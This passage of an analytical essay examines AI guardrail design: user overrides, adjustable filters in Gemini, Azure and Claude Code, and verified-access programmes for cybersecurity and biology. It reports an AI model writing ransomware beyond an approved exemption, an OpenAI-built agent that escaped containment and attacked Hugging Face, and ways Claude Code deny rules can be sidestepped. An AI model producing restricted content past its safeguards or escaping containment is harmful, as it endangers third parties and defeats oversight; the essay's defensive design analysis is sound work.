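Delay also matters, because a check that takes three days doesn't help someone whose network is under attack today. The model also leaves out the check's expense and its burden on users, including the privacy they give up when they attach their names to sensitive questions. Wybitul puts an established identity check at less than $2 per user, but that is the provider's expense and doesn't include the user's time or the risk of a leak.

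The rate of 100 harmful requests per million would also change, because criminals would come to a provider that offered a free override, and professionals who had stopped using the assistant might return.

The most serious problem with the sum is that it lets a benefit to one person cancel a harm to someone else. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether that is acceptable, because it is an ethical question.

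### Autonomy and paternalism

Altman defended adult mode by saying OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He compared adult mode to the age limits on R-rated films and said the company should allow people a lot of freedom to use AI as they want. He made exceptions for content that harms others and for users in a mental-health crisis. When OpenAI delayed the product, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

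The same argument has a longer history in social media. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) describes growing calls from critics and scholars to move moderation decisions from platforms to individual users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that personal settings may be the easiest way to resolve disputes over moderation, because people who disagree can each have the feed they prefer.

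Users are more divided. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 US adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. When respondents had to choose between platform-wide removal and personal settings, 55.3% chose personal settings for sexually explicit content, and about 52% did for each of the other two. But 66.2% also agreed at least somewhat that platforms should ban sexually explicit content, so many respondents supported both a ban and personal settings.

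The survey also found that the more strongly people believed a kind of content influenced others, the less likely they were to choose personal settings for it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale lowered the odds of that choice by about 26% for hate speech and 14% for sexual content. Respondents thought others were much more susceptible than they were, which Jhaver and Zhang take as a sign that the public overestimates the effect on others. Providers should therefore be wary of using public worry to measure harm.

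The survey is better evidence for letting adults choose what they read than for letting them have an AI assistant make whatever they ask for. A social media setting hides or shows posts that somebody has already written, while an override makes the assistant produce something new, which the user can then send to other people.

The best reply to the autonomy argument is that users' choices may not be as free as it requires. *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook* (Jhaver, 2024), a survey of 1,061 people, found that fear of missing out and social media addiction made users more vulnerable. OpenAI's advisers similarly warned that sexual conversations in adult mode could foster unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and said nobody yet knows how addictive these models can be. The provider's design also affects what people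 choose. *User empowerment and content control tools*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports a trial in which small interface changes altered how much people used such tools.

This reply justifies some care in how the override is designed, but it doesn't justify blocking every adult, since the same could be said of alcohol or gambling. Someone who turns on explicit fiction in the settings, before any conversation has started, is more likely to be making a considered choice than someone who presses a button in the middle of an intense exchange. Users should be able to turn explicit fiction off just as easily, and protections for people in crisis should stay on either way.

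### The provider's responsibility to other people

Companies such as Anthropic that restrict uses in cybersecurity and biology start from Altman's exception for harm to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that providers check users' identity and trustworthiness before giving them access to dual-use capabilities, much as banks must vet their customers. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), such checks would let virologists do their work and let a provider withdraw access from anyone who abused it.

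The bank comparison also involves legal liability. Helton (2026), a security practitioner, notes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that US law made banks liable for what criminal customers did with their money, and that "willful blindness" was no defence. Helton suspects that AI companies may be preparing for similar lawsuits and isn't sure whether the checks serve safety or legal protection.

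His own experience also shows that an override can lift too much. Anthropic approved him within days for dual-use security work and told him that ransomware remained off limits. He then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. We can't tell from one account how often this happened, and he tested an older model than Fable 5. But in practice the override covered more than the work Anthropic had approved, which leaves third parties less protected than the written rule suggests.

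A block can also harm third parties, which weakens the responsibility argument. If a classifier blocks a hospital's security team and patient records leak as a result, those patients didn't agree to the risk either. A provider will hear about an attack that its model assisted, perhaps in court, but will probably never hear about one that a blocked defender failed to stop. It therefore has an incentive to worry more about the first, even if the second does as much damage.

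### When a block stops the defenders

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial language models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

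*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage".

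*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) made this argument a year earlier. Attackers can use open models that are only slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or, if they work for a government, build their own. If providers deny dual-use tools to every defender, organisations become steadily more exposed to attacks that use similar tools. The report calls this an "offensive overhang". Campbell and colleagues found that models refused most often where defenders most needed help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker uses them.

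Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion than its supporters did. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, also opposed removing the guardrails and called instead for controlled access to the restricted capabilities. An unrestricted override would have helped Hugging Face, but also every attacker using the same commercial models.

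The case is also an imperfect example of criminals exploiting unguarded tools. The intruder turned out to be an agent built with OpenAI technology that had escaped containment, so nobody had chosen a model for its lack of safeguards. The case does clearly show that blocks delayed a real defence. Some of those blocks may have been errors, since Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, for instance, classify log analysis and incident response as benign uses. Hugging Face didn't name the models it tried, so we can't tell whether it needed an override or just a classifier that applied its rules correctly.

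OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack. The next company to be attacked will get access too late unless it applies beforehand. A provider that relies on verification therefore needs to approve likely defenders in advance or be able to approve them within minutes.

### People without credentials

Verification works best for people with an employer, a recognised profession and documents to prove both. Delangue also objected to this, writing that all defenders need powerful models and "not just a few selected ones". His company's business relies on open models, but the complaint doesn't depend on his motives, because a self-taught researcher who finds flaws in her spare time may be as skilled as a consultant and have no documents to upload.

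Advocates of verification concede much of this. Wybitul warns that some countries don't issue the certificates a provider might demand, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get them. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme of managed access that would leave out small businesses and the general public. The paper proposes prioritising defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, since everyone who uses a program benefits when its maker fixes a flaw. For the most dangerous capabilities, it suggests that a trusted operator test other organisations' systems for them. A small hospital could then learn where its weak points are without access to the model that found them.

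Wybitul also has a more direct answer, which is that nobody is worse off if a provider asks for verification only for requests it would otherwise have blocked. People with credentials gain an option, and everyone else is still blocked.

That holds as long as the provider does not change the block. Once verification exists, the provider has more reason to widen the block, because it can tell professionals who complain to apply for access. Wybitul's proposal goes in this direction by refusing borderline requests until the user verifies. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries come largely from people who work on or study biology, and those without an institutional affiliation would lose answers they can get today.

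Wybitul's comparison leaves out a second, relative loss. If large companies can use the best models to find and fix their flaws, attackers may turn to small companies that can't. A provider can reduce the first loss by recording what unverified users could get before the scheme began and not taking it away without a separate reason. Small organisations need something more, such as the testing service, because leaving their access unchanged won't protect them from attackers whose other targets have become harder.

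## Letting developers and administrators change the filters

Users often can't change the filter that blocks their requests. A developer or administrator may have set it months earlier for thousands of people, most of whom will never learn that the setting exists.

### The chain of authority

Up to five parties can decide how strictly a guardrail layer works:

- The provider trains the main model and decides which protections nobody else can switch off.
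- A cloud platform, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, may host the model for its own customers and add filters.
- A developer builds a product on the model and chooses the filter settings in the product's code.
- An administrator sets rules for everyone in an organisation that uses the product.
- The end user types the request.

Each party can normally act only within the limits that the parties above it set. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who writes software with Claude Code is a developer by profession but the end user of that product.

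Suppose a company builds a homework assistant on Google's Gemini models. Its developer switches on a hate speech filter, finds that it blocks questions about Nazi propaganda, and switches it off. A school then buys the assistant for its 13-year-olds. The developer gets fewer complaints, but the pupils read whatever the filter would have blocked. Neither the pupils nor the school's administrator can see the setting, because it is in the company's code.

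If the developer picks the strictest setting, the filter blocks legitimate answers for a history class, and the developer may never hear about it.

A developer who loosens a filter accepts the risk on behalf of the product's users, unlike an adult who loosens one only for their own reading. How much freedom a developer should have therefore depends on who those users are, which the provider usually doesn't know.

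### Adjustable filters on hosted models

Other companies' software uses Google's models through the Gemini API. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories that developers can adjust in the API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For each one, the developer can leave the filter off or choose among three levels. "Block few" blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" also blocks content with a medium probability, and "Block most" also blocks content with a low probability.

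Like OpenAI's moderation scores, these levels reflect how likely the content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. A developer who chooses "Block few" may therefore let through some of the most serious content.

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, every adjustable filter is off by default, because Google considers the main model's own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Developers can therefore only make the filtering stricter than the default, although Google still suggests that the maker of a video game might want to allow more dangerous content.

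Some protections stay on regardless of the developer's settings. *Safety settings* gives child safety as an example. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and describes a fixed filter on answers that might expose sensitive personal data such as account numbers. One of the two guides lists jailbreaks as the fifth adjustable category, while the other lists content that could mislead voters. Developers should test that a category works in their own product before relying on it.

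The app guide also describes two settings that stop a filter from blocking. With `BLOCK_NONE`, Google still rates each prompt and answer and returns the ratings to the app, while with `OFF` it returns none. `BLOCK_NONE` is usually the better choice because the ratings show what the filter would have stopped. However, the ratings go to the company that made the app, so the school in the example would have to ask the company for them.

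Microsoft keeps more control over the models it hosts on Azure. Its filters sort content by severity into safe, low, medium and high. In May 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* said that the filters blocked medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and answers by default. Any customer could make the filters stricter or loosen them to block only high-severity content. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explained that customers could adjust the filters for prompts and answers separately.

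Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, even partly, and only those it classed as "managed" could apply. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* stated in February 2025 that nobody could become a managed customer at the time, so new customers couldn't get approval even if they had a good reason. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, online in May 2026, also said that most customers can't disable the default filter without special approval.

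Microsoft handled two other detectors differently, one for jailbreaks and one for copyrighted text and code. Both were on by default, and any customer could switch them off. But customers had to keep some of them on in certain uses to stay covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims. A customer who loosens the filter therefore bears part of the risk, unlike the homework company in the example.

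Azure labels even content that it rates as safe. Microsoft also monitors the service for signs that someone is breaking its terms. This monitoring is separate from the filters, so loosening a filter doesn't hide misuse from Microsoft.

Microsoft lets developers of apps that use the generative AI built into Windows make the filters stricter than the default, but not looser. The default level is "medium", and developers can choose the stricter "low", but the looser "high" is not available.

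| | What the adjustable filter blocks by default | Loosest setting without approval | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Nothing | Off | Low probability and above |
| Azure (documentation from 2024 and 2025) | Medium and high severity | High severity only | Low severity and above |
| Windows AI | More than the "medium" level permits | Same as the default | More than the "low" level permits |

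A default filter protects users whose developer never opens the settings, and a limit on loosening it protects users whose developer wants something weaker. The Gemini API has neither in the adjustable categories, so users depend on the main model's training and the fixed protections. That should mean fewer false positives than on Azure, but a developer can find out how much harmful content gets through only by testing the product with realistic questions. For a product aimed at children, I expect Azure's default to be the safer starting point because the developer doesn't have to remember to switch anything on.

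### Rule precedence in Claude Code

A company that uses Claude Code can have an administrator's rules and a developer's rules that conflict. Two systems apply them, one after the other. Permission rules come first and match the text of a command. The auto mode classifier comes second and reads rules written in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier has three kinds of rule:

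- `hard_deny` blocks an action whatever the exceptions are and whatever the user asks for.
- `soft_deny` blocks an action unless an exception covers it or the user has asked for that exact action.
- `allow` creates an exception to `soft_deny`.

The administrator distributes "managed settings" to everyone in the organisation, and each developer has a personal settings file. The classifier combines the rules from both. A developer can't delete the administrator's rules but can add an exception to them.

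#### Two conflicting rules

Suppose a company has a staging server, where it tests software before release. The testing team doesn't want anyone to replace the software there in the middle of a test, so the administrator puts this in the managed settings:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "soft_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never deploy to the staging server: the testing team schedules every deployment"
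    ]
  }
}
```

A developer finds this inconvenient and adds an exception to the personal file, `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "allow": [
      "$defaults",
      "Deploying to the staging server is allowed: staging is separate from production"
    ]
  }
}
```

In both files, `"$defaults"` keeps Anthropic's built-in rules of that kind. The agent then prepares to run `./deploy.sh staging`:

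1. Claude Code checks the permission rules and finds none that match.
2. The classifier finds that the company's `soft_deny` rule covers the command.
3. It finds that the developer's `allow` rule covers the command too. The exception takes precedence, so the command runs.

The developer deploys the new version to the server, and the testing team loses its test. Anthropic warns administrators that the combination is "additive, not a hard policy boundary". The name `soft_deny` suggests that the rule can be overridden, but an administrator who writes "Never deploy" could easily believe that it will block every deployment.

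#### Making the block hold

The administrator can use a permission rule instead:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Bash(./deploy.sh staging *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs commands, and the star matches any further text, including none. Claude Code applies this rule before it consults the classifier, so neither the developer's exception nor an instruction to the agent can lift it. A more specific permission can't lift it either, because a deny rule always takes precedence over an allow rule. In Anthropic's example, a company denies every command beginning with `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, and a developer then can't allow one harmless `aws` command.

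However, a permission rule covers only the forms of a command that someone thought of. The agent could write `bash deploy.sh staging`, which does the same thing but doesn't match the rule. Anthropic gives the example of a ban on `git push` that doesn't stop `git -C . push`. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since programmers also write commands in different ways. The unmatched command then goes to the classifier, where the developer's exception still applies, so the testing team can still lose its test even though nobody can override the deny rule.

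A managed `hard_deny` rule closes most of that gap because the classifier judges what a command does, though it makes mistakes. The developer's exception doesn't affect the rule. But the developer may have a permission rule that allows `./deploy.sh` commands, perhaps from choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" at an earlier prompt. By default, Claude Code lets such narrow rules approve a command before the classifier runs, so the classifier never applies `hard_deny`. The administrator can prevent this by setting `classifyAllShell` to true, which sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier and makes each one slower.

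| Where the company puts its rule | Can the developer's classifier exception lift it? | Can the developer's instruction to the agent lift it? | Does it cover other ways of writing the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `soft_deny` | Yes | Yes, if it names the exact action | Usually |
| `hard_deny` | No | No | Usually |
| `permissions.ask` | No | No, the developer still has to approve a prompt | No |
| `permissions.deny` | No | No | No |

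For an important ban, the administrator should block the usual command with `permissions.deny` and the others with `hard_deny`, and send all shell commands to the classifier.

#### Changing what a rule means

The ban on sending a company's data outside is a built-in `hard_deny` rule. Users can't lift it by asking the agent, but they can change it in the settings. If someone writes their own `hard_deny` list without `"$defaults"`, their list replaces the built-in rule. The editing screen in Claude Code inserts `"$defaults"` when someone adds a first block or exception, but people who edit the file by hand must add it themselves.

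Developers can also loosen the same rule less obviously by adding to the list of trusted destinations, which determines what counts as "outside". Adding a personal storage account, for example, changes what the rule forbids without editing the rule itself, so a company should review additions to the list as carefully as changes to the rules.

After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code also offers to draft this list from the project's files and from the addresses and commands in recent sessions. This should prevent many false positives. But the company doesn't necessarily trust an address just because the agent contacted it last week, and the user has to accept or reject the draft as a whole. Someone who has just been interrupted several times will probably accept it, though they can edit individual entries afterwards.

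### Policies that never reach the machine

A company can deliver managed settings in several ways, such as through Anthropic's website or as a file on each computer. Anthropic explains that if two teams use different methods, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the higher-ranked source and ignores the other without a warning. A deny rule that a security team deployed to every laptop could therefore stop applying when another team publishes an unrelated setting on the website. The administrator can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

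A managed settings file on a laptop doesn't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, and a developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit it. Managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by using the same model through another tool.

When a policy contains an error, Claude Code usually applies the stricter result. If it can't read a list of classifier blocks, it also withholds the exceptions and trusted destinations beside it, so that nobody gets the permissions without the restrictions. If the policy file isn't valid JSON, the settings format, Claude Code won't start. But if the operating system won't let Claude Code open the file, and no other policy exists, every session starts without the policy. To catch such silent failures, administrators should try a forbidden command on a few ordinary employees' machines after each change.

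### Choices for a designer

#### Separate fixed rules from adjustable ones

Designers should keep fixed rules and adjustable ones in different places and give them clearly different names. In Claude Code's settings, `soft_deny` looks almost identical to `hard_deny`, although `soft_deny` is a default that colleagues may change and `hard_deny` is a ban.

The fixed list should be short, because no developer or administrator can correct its false positives. A block notice should also identify which kind of rule caused the block. The Gemini API returns the code `prohibited_content` when a prompt contains material that Google always forbids, and `safety` when a safety filter stops a prompt or an answer. A developer who sees `prohibited_content` knows that changing the settings won't help.

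#### Let lower levels tighten the rules

People lower in the chain should be able to make a filter stricter without asking, but should need permission to loosen it. If a higher number means stricter blocking, the rule is

*strictness applied = the higher of the floor and the chosen level*

where the floor is the minimum that somebody higher up has set. Take the four Gemini settings as 0 (Off) to 3 (Block most), and suppose that the homework company lets schools set a floor. The school sets it at 2. If the app's own setting is 0, pupils still get 2. If a teacher of younger children chooses 3, that class gets 3.

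Claude Code follows this principle for settings that arrive with a shared project. According to Anthropic's documentation, the project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the developer confirms that they trust the folder. Otherwise, anyone who could add a file to the project could give the agent new permissions on their colleagues' computers. For the same reason, the auto mode classifier ignores classifier settings in the project's files.

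A strict floor can block legitimate work because administrators can't foresee every exception. Anthropic says that only an Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account can edit the managed settings on its website, so a developer with an urgent problem may have to wait for one of a few people. Some will switch to a tool that the policy doesn't cover. A company can make this less likely by permitting exceptions for particular groups. Anthropic's Enterprise plan allows different managed settings for different groups, so the testing team could be allowed to deploy to staging while the `hard_deny` rule still applies to everyone else.

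Tightening a filter also harms some people, such as the history class in the homework example, so whoever tightens it should receive the complaints. A lock meant to prevent loosening can also remove restrictions. For example, Claude Code's `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes it ignore all permission rules from developers' own files, including those that add restrictions. A developer who had barred the agent from reading a file of passwords would lose that protection unless the administrator added the same rule. It would be better to ignore only the rules that grant extra permissions.

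#### Show users which settings apply

In Claude Code, the command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules that the classifier is using after all the sources are combined. The `/status` command lists the settings files in use and any managed source that Claude Code skipped, but not which file supplied a particular setting. According to Anthropic, the notice of a block can include the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

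People who use an app built on Gemini may learn much less. Google advises developers to show a friendly message explaining that the request didn't meet the app's content guidelines. A pupil who reads this can't tell whether Google, the company or the school made the decision, so doesn't know whom to ask. A more useful message would name the category, the organisation that chose the setting, and who can change it. It could leave out the exact threshold, since knowing it would help attackers more than pupils.

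## Granting exemptions to verified users

Some blocks protect people outside the company that uses the assistant, so the company's developers and administrators shouldn't be able to lift them on their own. Providers can still exempt verified users. Because one bad approval can let through many harmful requests, providers attach conditions that continue to apply after approval.

### The life of an exemption

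Suppose a hypothetical firm of six people breaks into hospitals' networks, at the hospitals' request, to find weak spots before criminals do. Its exemption could go through eight steps:

| Step | What happens | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | One administrator applies for the whole firm | Employees getting access that the firm doesn't know about |
| Identity check | The provider checks the administrator's passport and the firm's business registration | Invented firms, and banned users who return under another name |
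| Description of the work | The firm explains what it does and shows an old test report | Real people with no need for the capability |
| Security conditions | The firm protects its accounts and computers | Criminals stealing an honest customer's access |
| Scope | The provider lifts only the blocks on network testing, for a named team | Wider damage if the provider has misjudged the firm |
| Monitoring | The provider stores requests and answers and looks for misuse | Approved users with dishonest purposes |
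| Renewal | The provider checks the facts again | Changes since the approval, such as new owners |
| Withdrawal | The provider ends the exemption | Further misuse after the provider discovers it |

Before approving an exemption, the provider checks only the applicant's past. It can learn how the firm uses the exemption only through monitoring, and it may discover misuse too late, because withdrawing the exemption can't take back an exploit the model has already written.

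### The vetted exemptions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting approved customers from the real-time classifiers that restricted its models' output on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff vetted each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

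According to the report, exemptions help researchers and should also reduce the number of jailbreaks in circulation, because fewer people would look for them. People whose legitimate work the classifiers block have less need for a jailbreak if they can apply for an exemption.

It also treats the exemptions as a possible route for attackers. A weapon-maker could get approved, or could steal an approved customer's API key, a string of characters that lets software use the model and works for anyone who has it. A stolen key would let the thief avoid classifiers that are hard to beat. In a public contest against an earlier set, 339 people got past the first question, but only four answered all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Their answers also usually had less detail than an unguarded model would give.

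Anthropic monitored how exempt customers used the model, imposed security requirements on them, and paid outside firms to watch for stolen keys for sale. It judged this kind of attack "overall unlikely" but published no supporting figures. Its policy at the time required the other controls on a trusted user to provide as much assurance as the safeguards they replaced, which is a useful standard for any designer.

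### The Cyber Verification Program in April 2026

Anthropic introduced its cybersecurity exemption in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists the first companies to announce in May that they had been approved. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to the more capable Mythos models.

The Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted blocks on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited uses. Applying was free, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days.

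A single exemption level is simple to run, but it treats very different jobs alike. An analyst who takes malware apart to see what it did needs much less help with attacks than a team that writes exploits. If both get the same exemption, the provider must allow either the analyst too much or the exploit team too little.

### The three tiers of October 2026

Anthropic split the programme into three tiers in October 2026. The new version covers Opus 5.5, which the old one had left out, along with Sonnet 5.5 and recent Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, sets out the tiers:

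| Tier | Examples of approved work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing (breaking into a network to test it), exploit development | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Up to 25 |

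The tiers are based on the work a user does, so a power company that only defends its grid should normally apply for Defense Access. Even the lowest tier gives verified individuals access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic used to reserve for selected organisations.

#### Evidence

Individuals need a physical government photo ID and a phone, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

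Red Team applicants have to show that attacking systems is their job. An established testing firm needs only one recognised proof, such as an accreditation from CREST, a professional body for security testers. The hypothetical hospital testers may have no such proof, but they can still qualify if they have been in business for a year, advertise their services publicly, employ two certified testers, and can supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. This route helps small firms that would otherwise lose out to famous ones, but a self-taught tester who works alone can't get above Defense Access.

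In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic does not ask for the approvals themselves, so it relies on the team to follow its own procedure.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Project Glasswing members move to this tier without a new review for the models they already use.

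#### What stays blocked

Users approved in any tier are still barred from some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), mass destruction of data, and physical damage. Any request with "stated malicious intent" is also prohibited, though this will catch only people who state their intent. The exemption doesn't affect the biology safeguards.

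Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. According to an approval email from Anthropic (2026), which a recipient posted online in September, users should first check that they are working in the organisation Anthropic approved and that the work falls within the scope of the approval. If both are true, they can report the block on a form.

#### How long approval takes

In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. It has since replaced this with targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. It warns that Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand, and it sets no target for Specialized Access.

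Two days is quick for an identity check but slow for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it.

#### Sign-in requirements

An attacker who can't pass verification may try to steal a verified account. For now, organisations with Defense Access must use some form of multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way when they sign in. They must also replace their API keys at least every seven days.

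From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop allowing long-lived API keys. A fake website can trick someone into typing a code from a text message, but a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key, works only with the real site. Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with workload identity federation, in which a company's software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential.

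The seven-day limit helps less against hackers than against weapon-makers. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 report that a weapon-maker without expertise would need the model's help for weeks or months, so losing the key after a week would disrupt the project. A hacker might finish breaking into a company's network in a day.

The higher tiers add conditions, including background checks, computers that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic's developer console can check some settings, such as whether API keys are off, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's declaration for background checks.

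#### Data retention

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring. The default for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Retention is awkward for security teams because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws. A thief could exploit the stored prompts, and some clients may forbid their testers to share such information at all.

Organisations that already have an exemption from retention can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage and monitor it there automatically. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join the programme yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged requests.

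#### Passing access to customers

By default, every tier covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems. The hospital testers could therefore get Red Team Access and still not be allowed to use it for any client. They need a further approval for each service they offer:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications and aims to answer in about a week.
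- In a constrained product, customers use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic now accepts these at the Defense level, provided that data retention stays on. Earlier in October, it wasn't reviewing them.
- Anthropic doesn't yet approve any product in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

The restrictions make sense because anyone who can instruct the exempt model effectively gets the exemption without being verified. They also create more paperwork for small testing firms, whose work is nearly all for clients.

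### Exemptions for life sciences

Biologists had to wait longer for an exemption they could apply for. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered a narrow one, stating that projects that might trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Otherwise, professional biologists and chemists had to use Opus models. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and that the first participants had enrolled.

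This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos announcement doesn't list the evidence applicants need, so a virologist at a small university laboratory can't tell from it whether the laboratory has a realistic chance of approval.

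OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved researchers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. Applicants have to request an application from their OpenAI account representative, which is easier for a drug company than for a researcher with an ordinary subscription.

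A biology exemption should be harder to get than a cybersecurity one. If a dishonest user learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous, closing the account won't remove that knowledge. In cybersecurity, the victim can at least sometimes fix the flaw the attacker used.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Because the request is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, OpenAI decided to look at who was asking. Approved users still couldn't create malware, steal data, or test systems without permission. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme.

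OpenAI later tied the levels of access to particular models. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme with two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for offensive testing.

#### What identity verification buys

To get Blue, individuals need to verify their identity, have a paid plan, and use a hardware security key, a small device they connect when signing in. Identity verification alone unlocks nothing, and OpenAI warns that people who pass it may still be turned down.

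| Level | What it adds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing; standard safeguards apply | – |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Approval of a person or an organisation |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more general models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Separate approval, normally for organisations only |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A cybersecurity model that OpenAI rates in its highest risk category | Red, plus approval for this model and a list of permitted network addresses |

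Blue does not reduce refusals for individuals on several of OpenAI's newer models, including Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra.

#### How much each level changes

OpenAI tested the levels on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share that each model completed:

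| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI described Blue at the time as removing the guardrails outside the model. Blue made almost no difference because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse these requests. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI had to train another model.

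OpenAI chose requests for offensive work but intends Blue for defence, so these results don't mean that Blue is useless. A test of malware analysis and incident response would be a better measure of its value. The 95% measures only how often the model complied, not how well the answers worked or whether the people who get Red deserve it.

Anthropic instead adjusts the safeguards on its existing models for each tier. That should make it easier to change what one customer may do, but every tier then uses the same model with its full abilities. OpenAI, by contrast, can restrict its most permissive model to Red members. However, training for compliance had at least one drawback, since GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

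#### Turning the exemption on

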